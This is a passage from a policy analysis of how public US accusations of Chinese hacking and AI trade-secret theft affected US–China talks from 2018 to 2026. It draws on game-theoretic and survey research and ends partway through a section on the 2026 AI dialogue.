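The summer's other spying operation was more successful. On 11 July Microsoft announced that a hacking group based in China had broken into email accounts at about 25 organisations, including government agencies. The hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge the digital passes that give access to accounts. Their victims included the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

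State Department staff had noticed the break-in in mid-June, just before Blinken flew to Beijing. It is unclear whether anyone had connected it to China by then, and the public did not learn of it until nearly a month later. Washington did not formally attribute the break-in to anyone that summer and announced no charges or sanctions.

Raimondo went to China at the end of August as planned, and said afterwards that she had complained to her hosts about the hacking. The two governments agreed to set up a working group on commercial issues, in which officials and business people would meet twice a year. They also began exchanging information on how Washington enforces its export controls, although Raimondo refused to negotiate the controls themselves. Experts from both countries were to discuss how to protect the trade secrets that companies reveal when they apply for licences, a subject that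 the Phase One deal had also covered.

### Why some talks stopped

The table adds the state of the talks about a year after each dispute.

| Dispute | Talks at stake | Immediate effect | About a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT10 charges, December 2018 | Trade negotiations | Went ahead | The two sides had agreed on Phase One |
| Equifax charges, February 2020 | Reviews of the Phase One deal | Went ahead | One review held; the next was overdue |
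| Exchange attribution, July 2021 | Sherman's visit to Tianjin | Went ahead | Biden and Xi had met by video |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Military, climate and police cooperation | China cancelled or suspended it | Climate talks were back; the military talks were not |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Blinken's visit to Beijing | Washington postponed it | Blinken had gone, and Biden and Xi had met |
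| Email hack, July 2023 | Raimondo's visit | Went ahead | The new commercial group had met |

The biggest difference between the two disputes of 2023 is that Americans could see the balloon. Television channels were following it across the country when Blinken was about to board his plane. Microsoft had already shut the hackers out when it disclosed the email hack, and there was nothing to film. The accusations of 2018 and 2021 were just as abstract to most people, even though allies joined in making them.

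The balloon also entered American airspace without permission, which Washington treats as a serious violation. Washington accepts in principle that states read ministers' email, so Raimondo could complain about it without claiming that China had done anything unusual. The balloon was both more visible and a different type of offence, and two cases are not enough to tell which difference mattered more.

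The value of the talks only partly explains whether they survived. It fits the trade negotiations, where Washington gave up sanctions to protect a deal it wanted. But Blinken's February visit was postponed even though both governments wanted it, while Sherman's visit went ahead with neither side hoping for much from it. Value may better explain whether talks resumed. Washington rescheduled Blinken's visit within months because it still wanted it. China was in no hurry to restore the military talks, which mattered more to the Americans, and neither government seems to have made much effort to revive the law enforcement and cybersecurity dialogue.

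It also matters which side stops the talks. China would not revive the Cyber Working Group while the 2014 charges stood. In 2023 the Americans had postponed the visit themselves, so they could reschedule it without a confession or an apology, though they still needed Beijing to agree on a date.

China's calmer reaction to hacking charges after 2014 has at least two possible explanations. China may have grown used to them. The first indictment of serving Chinese officers was a shock, but by the end of 2018 American prosecutors had announced three cases involving the Ministry of State Security within a few months. Another possible explanation is that after 2017 China had no active cyber dialogue with the United States to walk out of. The remaining talks were about trade or the relationship in general, so these years do not show how Beijing would react to a hacking charge during regular cyber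 talks.

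## What research says about accusing a rival in public

A public accusation of hacking stopped one set of US–China talks in 2014, but most later accusations did not stop any. There are too few cases to explain the difference. Research on two narrower questions helps: when the victim of a cyberattack gains by naming the attacker, and how hard the Chinese public makes it for Beijing to compromise once a dispute is in the open. Hardly any of this research is about talks, so applying it to them is partly guesswork.

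### When silence pays

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models a cyberattack and the victim's response as a two-player "blame game". The attacker first decides whether to attack, which would benefit it and harm the victim. The victim then decides whether to blame the attacker, which in this model can mean anything from a public statement to a counterattack.

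The outcome depends on whether the attacker is "vulnerable", meaning that blame can hurt it. An attacker may be vulnerable because the victim can hit back, for instance, or because it is in a weak diplomatic position and fears exposure. The attacker knows whether it is vulnerable, and a "knowledgeable" victim knows too. Other victims either cannot prove who attacked them or cannot tell whether blame would hurt the attacker. They rely on v, their estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable.

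The table shows what the victim gains or loses by its choice, on top of the loss L.

| Victim's choice | Knowledgeable victim | Other victims |
|---|---|---|
| Blames a vulnerable attacker | Gains g | Gains g |
| Blames an attacker that is not vulnerable | Loses c | Loses C, which is at least as large as c |
| Stays silent | Loses N | Loses n, which is no larger than N |

If a government stays silent about a rival's spying, the public may ask why it did nothing, and people are less forgiving if the government clearly knew who was responsible. But an accusation that achieves nothing shows the government's weakness and may provoke retaliation.

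Edwards and colleagues argue that a victim that knows who attacked it should always blame the attacker if blame would hurt the attacker. Otherwise, it should do so only if the benefit to itself outweighs the cost. They cite Japan as a case where silence made sense. When China halted rare earth exports to make Japan release a detained fishing captain, Japan did not accuse Beijing directly because it had no good way to punish China. In 2016, by contrast, public anger pushed Washington to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic Party, although Obama doubted that shaming Moscow would work.

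If a victim that is not knowledgeable blames its rival, it gains g with probability v and loses C with probability 1 − v, for an average payoff of vg − (1 − v)C. If it stays silent, it loses n. Blaming is therefore better than silence only if v is greater than (C − n)/(g + C).

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. The victim thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the attacker is vulnerable.

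| Situation | g | C | n | Lowest v at which blame pays | Value of blame | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the government knows | 4 | 6 | 1 | 50% | −2 | −1 |
| The press has reported the theft | 4 | 6 | 3 | 30% | −2 | −3 |
| The press has reported it, and blame would end talks worth 4 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 70% | −6 | −3 |

In the first situation, the victim should stay silent. A press leak makes blame the better choice, even though the victim has learned nothing new about the attacker. If the victim also values talks with the attacker, silence is better again. This last row extends the published model, which includes retaliation in C but leaves out talks. Losing the talks would hurt the accuser even if the accusation also hurt the attacker, so the example subtracts their value from g as well.

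The attacker's decision is simpler. If blame cannot hurt it, it should always attack. If blame can hurt it and it expects the victim to speak up, it should attack only when G, its gain from the attack, is greater than l, the damage it would suffer from blame. Better attribution therefore helps the victim less than one might expect, because it makes blame more certain but does not deter an attacker that gains more from the theft than it loses from being blamed.

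The model leaves out private complaints, which matter a great deal in diplomacy. The one Washington made to Beijing in 2012, for example, would count as neither blame nor silence. The model will also fit almost any outcome if a researcher can choose the attacker's type after the fact. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the fall in Chinese commercial hacking may show that Beijing was vulnerable to exposure, but elsewhere they offer Chinese industrial espionage as a possible case of an attacker that was not. Both could be true at different times. The researchers present the model as a source of questions for policymakers and say it does not recommend particular policies, which seems the right way to use it.

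### Indictments as a form of blame

In the same article, Edwards and colleagues suggest that charging individual hackers may have been Washington's best option against China, because responding in kind would have legitimised the commercial spying it condemned. They accept that the charges may have had little effect on the hackers or their government. However, according to the headline of a Washington Post article they cite at this point, Chinese cybertheft waned after the indictments, which is consistent with FireEye's figures.

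"The Blame Game" treats an indictment and a threat of sanctions as equivalent, although the threat leaves the accuser with more to bargain with. It therefore cannot show which kind of blame damages talks least.

### Whether Chinese leaders pay for backing down

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down after a public dispute. The political scientist James Fearon developed the idea in 1994, and researchers long assumed that it applied mostly to democracies, where voters can remove a leader. If Chinese leaders face audience costs too, a public accusation could make it harder for them to keep talking to the accuser, but only if people in China saw talking as backing down.

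Li and Chen (2018) report the most detailed Chinese results in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*. They surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults online in 2014 and 2015. The first 3,261 took part in a replication of an American experiment by Michael Tomz. All of them read that one country had invaded another. Some then read that China stayed out, while others read that China threatened the invader, or went as far as using force, and then backed down. The table shows how much higher disapproval was, in percentage points, when China backed down than when it stayed out.

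| What the government did before backing down | China | United States (Tomz) |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed its forces | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and suffered casualties | 13 | 32 |

The Chinese public punishes empty threats, but less than Americans do, and the difference is widest when troops are involved. Li and Chen think some Chinese participants gave their government credit for showing strength. After an empty verbal threat, most of the extra disapproval came from people who would otherwise have been neutral, and the government's supporters mostly stayed loyal.

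The third round of the survey is more relevant here than the invasion story because it is closer to diplomacy. In May 2015, 2,114 people read about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 8.7 points higher when China promised to take part and then broke its word than when it stayed out from the start. Among the critics who gave a usable reason, 62 per cent mentioned China's reputation or credibility.

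This suggests that audience costs can also protect talks, because a leader who has publicly agreed to a dialogue may face public disapproval for leaving it. However, nobody in the peacekeeping story had insulted China. After an accusation, the disapproval is probably weaker because the government can say that the other side's insult left it no choice.

It is less clear how citizens would punish their leaders. About three quarters of the people who disapproved in the first round said they would write or forward posts about it online. That is a mild punishment, and fewer people might do it than say so in a survey. But the Chinese government watches social media closely and worries that online anger could turn into protests.

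### Talking tough and compromising anyway

Chinese leaders have ways to limit public disapproval when they back down. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. They also accepted restraint more readily when the government said restraint would bring success later.

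Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested concessions more directly, in a 2015 experiment about an imaginary crisis between China and Japan. They measured how people rated a leader who made concessions, and whether five explanations or circumstances improved the rating. Approval rose when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, pointed to the harm a conflict would do to China's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell only when the leader gave way to American military threats, and it fell most among nationalists and hawks.

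The 2015 cyber agreement fits this fairly well, because Xi could present the pledge as existing policy. The earlier threat of sanctions seems not to fit, but the experiment tested military threats, which people may resent more than sanctions threats.

Public anger at a foreign government can also build before anyone has made a threat or a promise. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined two survey experiments with a comparison of opinion around American naval patrols in the South China Sea. It found that people who regard a foreign act as a provocation expect their government to respond and disapprove if it does not. Drawing on some of the same research, *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (Weiss, 2016) reports that disapproval of the government rose when people read a reminder of American bombers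 flying through an air zone that China claims, and that approval dipped after each of two patrols, in October 2015 and January 2016. In separate experiments on coercion, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang also found strong evidence that provocation has this effect, and weaker evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation explain it.

A government that wants to answer an accusation and keep talking should therefore protest loudly but vaguely. It can call the charge a fabrication and warn of unspecified consequences, as Beijing has done many times since 2018. It should avoid naming a penalty it does not want to impose and avoid telling its own citizens that the accusation is a national humiliation, because they will then expect it to act. If it later makes a concession, it needs its own reason for doing so.

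The accuser can help by limiting publicity. Weiss advised Washington in 2016 to combine "a minimum of publicity" with a clear legal rationale, although that advice concerned a court ruling on the South China Sea. Indictments provide a clear legal rationale but attract a lot of publicity.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

The participants were judging their government on territorial disputes, an invasion and a peacekeeping mission. Disputed islands probably provoke stronger feelings than a complaint about stolen files. In a hacking case, the Chinese government is also the accused, and many people may never hear the details unless state media choose to report them. Beijing can increase or reduce public attention. After the South China Sea ruling went against China, state media on the messaging service WeChat stressed that the best response was to ignore the ruling, according to Weiss.

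The samples are another problem. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, warns that online panels contain too many young, urban and educated people, some of whom rush through surveys for money. Many Chinese respondents also hide their criticism. In one study Truex describes, about 95 per cent of people expressed support for Xi when asked directly, but only 65 to 70 per cent did when the method concealed individual answers. Hiding criticism distorts the experiments less than it does ordinary polls, because participants in every group have the same reason to be careful. It could still make audience costs look smaller than they are, if critics in the "backed down" groups kept quiet.

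The Chinese government also doesn't always do what the public wants. An American patrol in the South China Sea in October 2015 made Xi's government less popular for a time and set off nationalist outrage online. Even so, Beijing's response was mild, as Chubb pointed out in *Why Was China’s Response to U.S. South China Sea Patrols So Mild?* Public anger makes restraint politically riskier for Chinese leaders, but they have been willing to accept that risk.

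Chinese citizens do not oppose every compromise, either. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese nationalism, concludes that support for hawkish policies can dwindle and give leaders a reason to back down. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) suggests that the public might even accept bargaining over territory with the Philippines if Manila loosened its military ties with Washington. A dialogue on a technical subject should be easier to defend than bargaining over territory.

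### How foreigners read Chinese anger

Beijing may hope that a show of public anger will make the accuser retreat. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) asked 799 international affairs experts, mostly in the Indo-Pacific, about hypothetical crises. When the scenario included public threats from Beijing, online outrage and street demonstrations, the experts thought Beijing was more likely to use force or economic punishment and less likely to back down. But the policies they then preferred generally went against Beijing's interests.

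Dislike of China has a similar effect. According to Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, people who dislike the country also tend to think it more determined in a crisis, which may harden their opposition to compromise. Americans who have just learned of a serious theft may respond to Chinese indignation in much the same way, though nobody has tested this.

In *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (2026), Chubb offers the more favourable reading that mass anger draws attention to a threat, while the state's visible control over that anger shows that it would withdraw the threat if its demands were met. By this logic, a state that suspends talks and names a condition while its streets stay calm is inviting the other side to bargain. This kind of signalling worked for China against the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal in 2012,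 but not after the 2014 indictment, when Washington was unwilling to meet the condition.

Americans are not especially hostile to talks before a public espionage dispute begins. In a July 2025 survey, a majority favoured cooperation and engagement with China, though Republicans remained focused on limiting its rise (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2025). The finding concerns China in general, so support for a dialogue on AI could be higher or lower.

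### Why nobody has measured the effect on talks

Revealing a theft can appear to harm talks even when it doesn't, because governments choose which thefts to reveal. Researchers call this a selection effect. In an invented example, Washington knows of 100 thefts, each shortly before a planned meeting with Beijing. Half occur when relations are good and half when relations are bad. One in ten meetings falls through in good times and four in ten in bad times, whether or not Washington reveals the theft. If Washington reveals 10 of the thefts from the good times and 40 from the bad times, 17 of the 50 meetings that follow a revealed theft fall through, compared with 8 of the 50 that follow a secret one.

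In this example, meetings would fall through after 34 per cent of the thefts made public and 16 per cent of those kept secret. Publicity would seem to have doubled the risk, even though it had no effect.

The record can also make public accusations look safer than they are, because Washington may accuse Beijing mainly when it expects the talks to survive, or soften the accusation to make sure they do. The trade talks of January 2019, for example, survived the APT10 charges but might not have survived the financial sanctions that Washington decided against.

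A good study would compare publicised thefts with similar ones that the victim knew about and kept secret, but outsiders cannot see the secret ones. Lists of public accusations, such as Rupp and Paulus's, exclude them by design. Survey experiments solve this selection problem by randomly assigning what people read, but they measure citizens' opinions rather than governments' decisions.

Statistical research on cyber cooperation has so far not examined what happens to talks after one side publicly exposes the other. *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?* (2020) found that a country's offensive and defensive cyber power did not affect its willingness to cooperate on cyber security. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that countries with strong hacking abilities are no less willing to join talks.

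### What to expect in later cases

If the blame game theory is roughly right, Washington is likely to delay or soften its accusations when it values a dialogue. It might complain in private first, blame companies instead of the Chinese state, or leave out sanctions. A leak or a company's report would probably make it speak sooner. It would count against the theory if Washington made a detailed accusation against the Chinese state just before a meeting it badly wanted, with no leak forcing it to speak.

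The Chinese experiments suggest that Beijing will usually respond with strong words and few specifics, and that talks it values will continue. If Beijing publicly sets a condition for returning to talks, the break should last longer, because dropping the condition would look like backing down. A dialogue that Xi has personally announced should be harder to abandon than one that diplomats run, so Beijing would be more likely to postpone a meeting than to withdraw. The evidence for this is thin and comes largely from an experiment about peacekeepers.

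Beijing is probably also more willing to make concessions that it can describe as mutual or as existing policy. Public American threats probably make concessions harder, although the 2015 sanctions threat shows that economic pressure does not always have this effect.

The most informative cases will be disclosures that neither government planned, such as a security firm's report or an unauthorised leak. Washington doesn't choose when these happen, so they come closest to removing the selection effect. If talks break down more often after them than after official accusations, governments have probably been timing their accusations to limit the harm to talks. The calm that followed most accusations since 2017 would then be a poor guide to the effect of an unplanned disclosure.

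## The first AI talks and the telecoms hacks, 2024 to 2025

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two months earlier, American prosecutors had charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets and seven other Chinese nationals with hacking for Beijing. In November 2024, US agencies confirmed that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks, and three days later Biden and Xi met and took a joint position on AI and nuclear weapons. The accusations did not stop either meeting, but the two governments did not hold a second official meeting on AI until 2026.

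### From Woodside to Geneva

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Arranging the talks took six months. The two countries also cooperated a little on AI at the United Nations, where China co-sponsored an American resolution in March 2024 and the United States supported a Chinese one in July. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) gives this sequence of events. Camp and Bachman wrote the study for Sandia, one of the American laboratories that took part in the nuclear exchanges with China in the 1990s.

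The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists a broader group on the Chinese side, with officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

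The talks were closed, and each government published its own summary. The Americans said they had stressed that AI systems must be safe and had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". The Star Tribune's *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* pointed out that they did not explain what misuse they meant, so it is unclear whether hacking came up. The Chinese said they wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance and had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, probably meaning the Commerce Department's export controls on advanced chips.

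Neither government announced an agreement or a date for a second meeting, whereas even the Cyber Working Group had ended its first session in 2013 with a plan to meet again. *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, found very little consensus and no material outcome, and Camp and Bachman also found the results limited. A first meeting on a new subject may help officials get to know each other, but that is hard to see from outside.

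Some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation had too many diplomats and general policy officials, and that the discussion did not seriously engage with the risks of the most advanced models, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, likewise think the talks drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political officials.

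The published lists do not fully support this account. China sent three bodies that work directly on technology, and the two Americans in charge were themselves policy officials. A ministry can send someone who knows little about AI, and outsiders do not know who else attended. But the account comes from the American side, and MacCarthy and Schonander also say that the Geneva talks focused on military AI, although neither government's summary mentions military AI.

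The two sides may have wanted to discuss different things. Geopolitechs, whose writer has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, says that American participants worry most about catastrophic accidents and losing control of future systems. It says Chinese participants care more about existing problems, such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Better-qualified delegations would still have had to agree on which of these to discuss.

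### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, during an Asia-Pacific economic summit. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for caution in developing military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) reported both points in nearly the same words.

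As published, the nuclear statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Camp and Bachman describe it more broadly as an agreement not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. A country could still let AI help detect an incoming attack or recommend targets. The statement does not define human control, and neither government can check whether the other is keeping to it.

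MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and that the two negotiated only when and how to say so. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also made modest claims for the statement. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he said there was no imminent danger of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and called the statement a starting point for work on nuclear and AI risks.

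The commitment was nevertheless a change in China's position. The United States had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022 and had been publicly urging China to follow. When a reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a similar text in Seoul, he would not say why it had changed its mind.

The Geneva meeting may have contributed to the Lima statement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, treats the statement as a product of that meeting, and American officials had hoped for such a commitment as an early result. But Sullivan also discussed AI risks with Xi in Beijing in late August. That visit may have mattered more than the experts' work in May, because the commitment needed Xi's approval.

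### A Google engineer and two groups of hackers

On 6 March 2024 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who had secretly been involved with two companies in China while working for Google. He faced four counts of stealing trade secrets (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). In February 2025, prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

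According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips in Google's data centres, the equipment that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train large models. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors did not charge him with taking model weights.

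A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, and one of its officials said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew he would be helping it. He let the theft convictions stand but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

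Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his Shanghai company, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus, and three related entities. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the department acted under a 2023 law requiring sanctions on foreigners who carry out or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets.

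The ruling was about what Ding knew and intended, so it does not show that Beijing had no interest in his work. He had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and prosecutors said he hoped to supply two state-controlled organisations. But when the two governments met in Geneva, the case was about an employee who stole for private companies, so Beijing did not have to defend itself against a charge of state theft.

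Later in March 2024, American prosecutors made a more direct accusation when they charged seven Chinese nationals over hacking by the group APT31 and linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security. The United States and Britain also imposed sanctions. The Geneva meeting still took place seven weeks later.

The largest dispute of the year concerned Salt Typhoon, the name American companies and officials use for the hackers who broke into telecoms networks. In late October the FBI and CISA said they were investigating intrusions by people affiliated with China. In a joint statement on 13 November, CISA (2024) and the FBI described "a broad and significant cyber espionage campaign".

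The hackers had entered the networks of several telecoms companies and stolen customers' call records. They had also gained access to the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics, and copied some of the information that American law enforcement agencies had requested under court orders. A list of wiretap targets can show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents are under suspicion. In their short public statement, the two agencies did not say whether the hackers had obtained such a list.

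According to the White House, Biden complained to Xi in Lima about cyberattacks on "civilian critical infrastructure" that threatened Americans' safety. The phrase could include telephone networks, but it better fits another American complaint, that Chinese hackers were placing malware in power, water and transport systems for use in a war. Washington also reads foreign officials' messages, so sabotage was easier to protest. Xi answered that there was no evidence for the claims and that China was itself a victim of cyberattacks.

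### What the overlap can show

| Date | Contacts on AI and science | Espionage disputes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to AI talks | |
| March 2024 | China co-sponsors an American resolution on AI | Charges against Ding and the APT31 hackers |
| May 2024 | Geneva meeting | |
| August 2024 | Sullivan discusses AI risks with Xi | |
| October 2024 | | US agencies say they are investigating the telecoms intrusions |
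| 13 November 2024 | | FBI and CISA confirm a broad spying campaign |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Biden complains about cyberattacks; Xi denies them |
| December 2024 | Renewal of the science agreement | US and allied agencies publish advice on securing telecoms networks |

The table shows that public accusations of Chinese hacking do not always stop AI talks. At their Lima meeting, the two presidents argued about hacking but also agreed on nuclear weapons. *Reading between the lines*, an analysis from Australia's Lowy Institute, found nothing new in Beijing's remarks on cyberattacks and singled out the sentence on nuclear weapons as the notable change in the American account.

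It is harder to tell whether the accusations limited what the talks achieved. Without them, the two sides might have announced more in Geneva or set a date for another meeting. Lima is also a weak test of whether accusations disrupt talks, because it was Biden's farewell meeting with Xi and both governments wanted a calm transition. Xi had little to gain from snubbing a president with two months left in office, and he needed a working relationship with the next one.

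The timing of the November telecoms statement is only weak evidence against the theory that Washington delays or softens accusations before a meeting it wants. The agencies had already acknowledged the intrusions in October, so silence in November would have hidden little. In the November statement, they named no ministry or individual hackers, announced no penalty and demanded nothing from Beijing. The statement might have looked much the same if the White House had been trying to protect the summit, though no public evidence shows that it was.

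These cases also don't show how Beijing would react to an accusation about AI itself. The hackers were after communications, and at the time of the Geneva talks prosecutors had tied Ding only to private companies. There was also no standing AI forum for China to suspend. In 2014 it could walk out of a working group that had a third meeting scheduled, but after Geneva it could let the talks lapse by doing nothing.

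The science and technology agreement suggests that distrust can also narrow cooperation without ending it. The two governments first signed the agreement in 1979, and critics in Congress had long argued that it helped China acquire American technology. In December 2024, a month after the telecoms statement, the governments renewed it for five years. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, so it can no longer serve as a basis for joint work on AI.

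### Why there was no second meeting

AI Safety in China calls the period after Geneva a "two year freeze". Neither government announced that it was suspending the talks, and they have given no joint explanation.

The mismatch between the delegations helps explain why the Americans were disappointed, but it is a weak reason not to meet again, because Washington could have asked for different people. Washington seems to have lost interest in using this forum for technical work, since it gathered AI safety institutes from several countries in San Francisco that November and did not invite China.

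Export controls did more lasting damage. China complained about them in Geneva, and Xi did so again in Lima, where Sullivan said the United States would keep restricting the most advanced chips. Geopolitechs reports that chips and computing power dominated the two countries' dealings on AI for most of the following year. Many Chinese analysts doubted that a government trying to slow China's AI industry could want safety talks for their own sake. But China had come to Geneva even though Washington had already imposed the controls, so the controls made a second meeting less attractive but not impossible.

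The change of administration fits the dates best, at least for 2025. Biden was president for the first eight months after Geneva and Trump for the next sixteen. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance Trump's team would continue the work. By April 2025, Camp and Bachman wrote, the new administration had not commented on whether it would continue the dialogue. It had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety, and Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could paralyse the industry. Geopolitechs describes the White House as cool towards the talks for most of the administration's first year.

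Trump's return cannot explain why officials failed to meet between May and November 2024, when an American election was approaching and export controls were already a grievance. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that his administration agreed to new AI talks in May 2026, so it did not oppose them on principle, but it probably saw little use for them in 2025.

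None of these accounts attributes the gap to the espionage charges. Camp and Bachman list industrial competition, the role of the United Nations and differences over values as the main obstacles, and leave out hacking and theft. Officials might have been angrier in private than outside researchers knew. But if the telecoms hacks had led Washington to end the AI talks, we would expect it to have treated hacking as a priority elsewhere, and in 2025 it reportedly did the opposite.

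Fear of espionage did matter, because it limits what a dialogue can cover even when nobody has made an accusation. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that joint testing of AI models would let American intelligence collect information on Chinese companies and their government work. American politicians had worried about the nuclear laboratory exchanges for similar reasons. But this fear does not explain why officials stopped holding meetings that were only for discussion.

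Unofficial contacts continued, unlike in 2014, when the main unofficial cyber dialogue was also on hold. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight track 1.5 or track 2 dialogues on AI between 2022 and spring 2024, two of them specifically on frontier model safety. Another, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been running for more than five years, produced a shared glossary of AI terms. But most participants in such talks came from foreign policy or the military, and few were engineers or worked for AI companies.

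### Accusations and restraint in 2025

China made several public accusations of its own in 2025. In April, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA, accused them of hacking the Asian Winter Games there, and offered a reward for information. This closely resembled the American practice of naming Chinese officers. China made the accusation about its national time centre in October, but Trump and Xi still met in South Korea later that month. The two governments were negotiating a truce in a new trade war, and neither let the hacking charges interfere.

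In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The hackers had access to the model as users and did not steal its weights. Beijing responded much as it had to earlier accusations, saying it opposed hacking. The charge came from a company and required no official answer, and there were no AI talks for China to leave in protest.

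Weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the US administration had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon and would not introduce major new export controls, according to Reuters' *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*. The newspaper cited several US officials and other people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the White House did not immediately respond to its questions.

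Other outlets repeated the story but relied on the same report, so they add little confirmation. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) also cited it, and judged that managing trade with Beijing mattered more to the administration than retaliating against its hackers. The Standard's *US-China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* provides separate evidence. It reports that Washington had put other technology measures on hold before Trump's planned trip to Beijing, including some that concerned Chinese telecoms companies and a maker of internet routers. The sanctions report is therefore plausible, though it rests on unnamed officials.

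If it is true, Washington again accused China publicly but withheld the penalty, as it had during the 2018 trade talks. Sanctions on the Ministry of State Security would have been much harsher than another statement, and Beijing might have responded by breaking off the trade talks. The truce survived the accusations in 2025, but that does not show it would have survived sanctions.

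## The distillation accusations and the revival of AI talks in 2026

In May 2026, two years after the Geneva meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to open a new AI dialogue. In July, American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and threatened sanctions. In September, they accused five more companies. The dialogue still began that month, as planned. These events are the closest test so far of how accusations about AI affect AI talks.

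### From the Beijing summit to the Moonshot accusation

CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent, in an interview during Trump's mid-May summit in Beijing, said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety and that the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead". He wanted to start from American values and best practices and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

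Beijing presented the agreement as one between equals. On 19 May the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on AI's development and governance, Xinhua reported.

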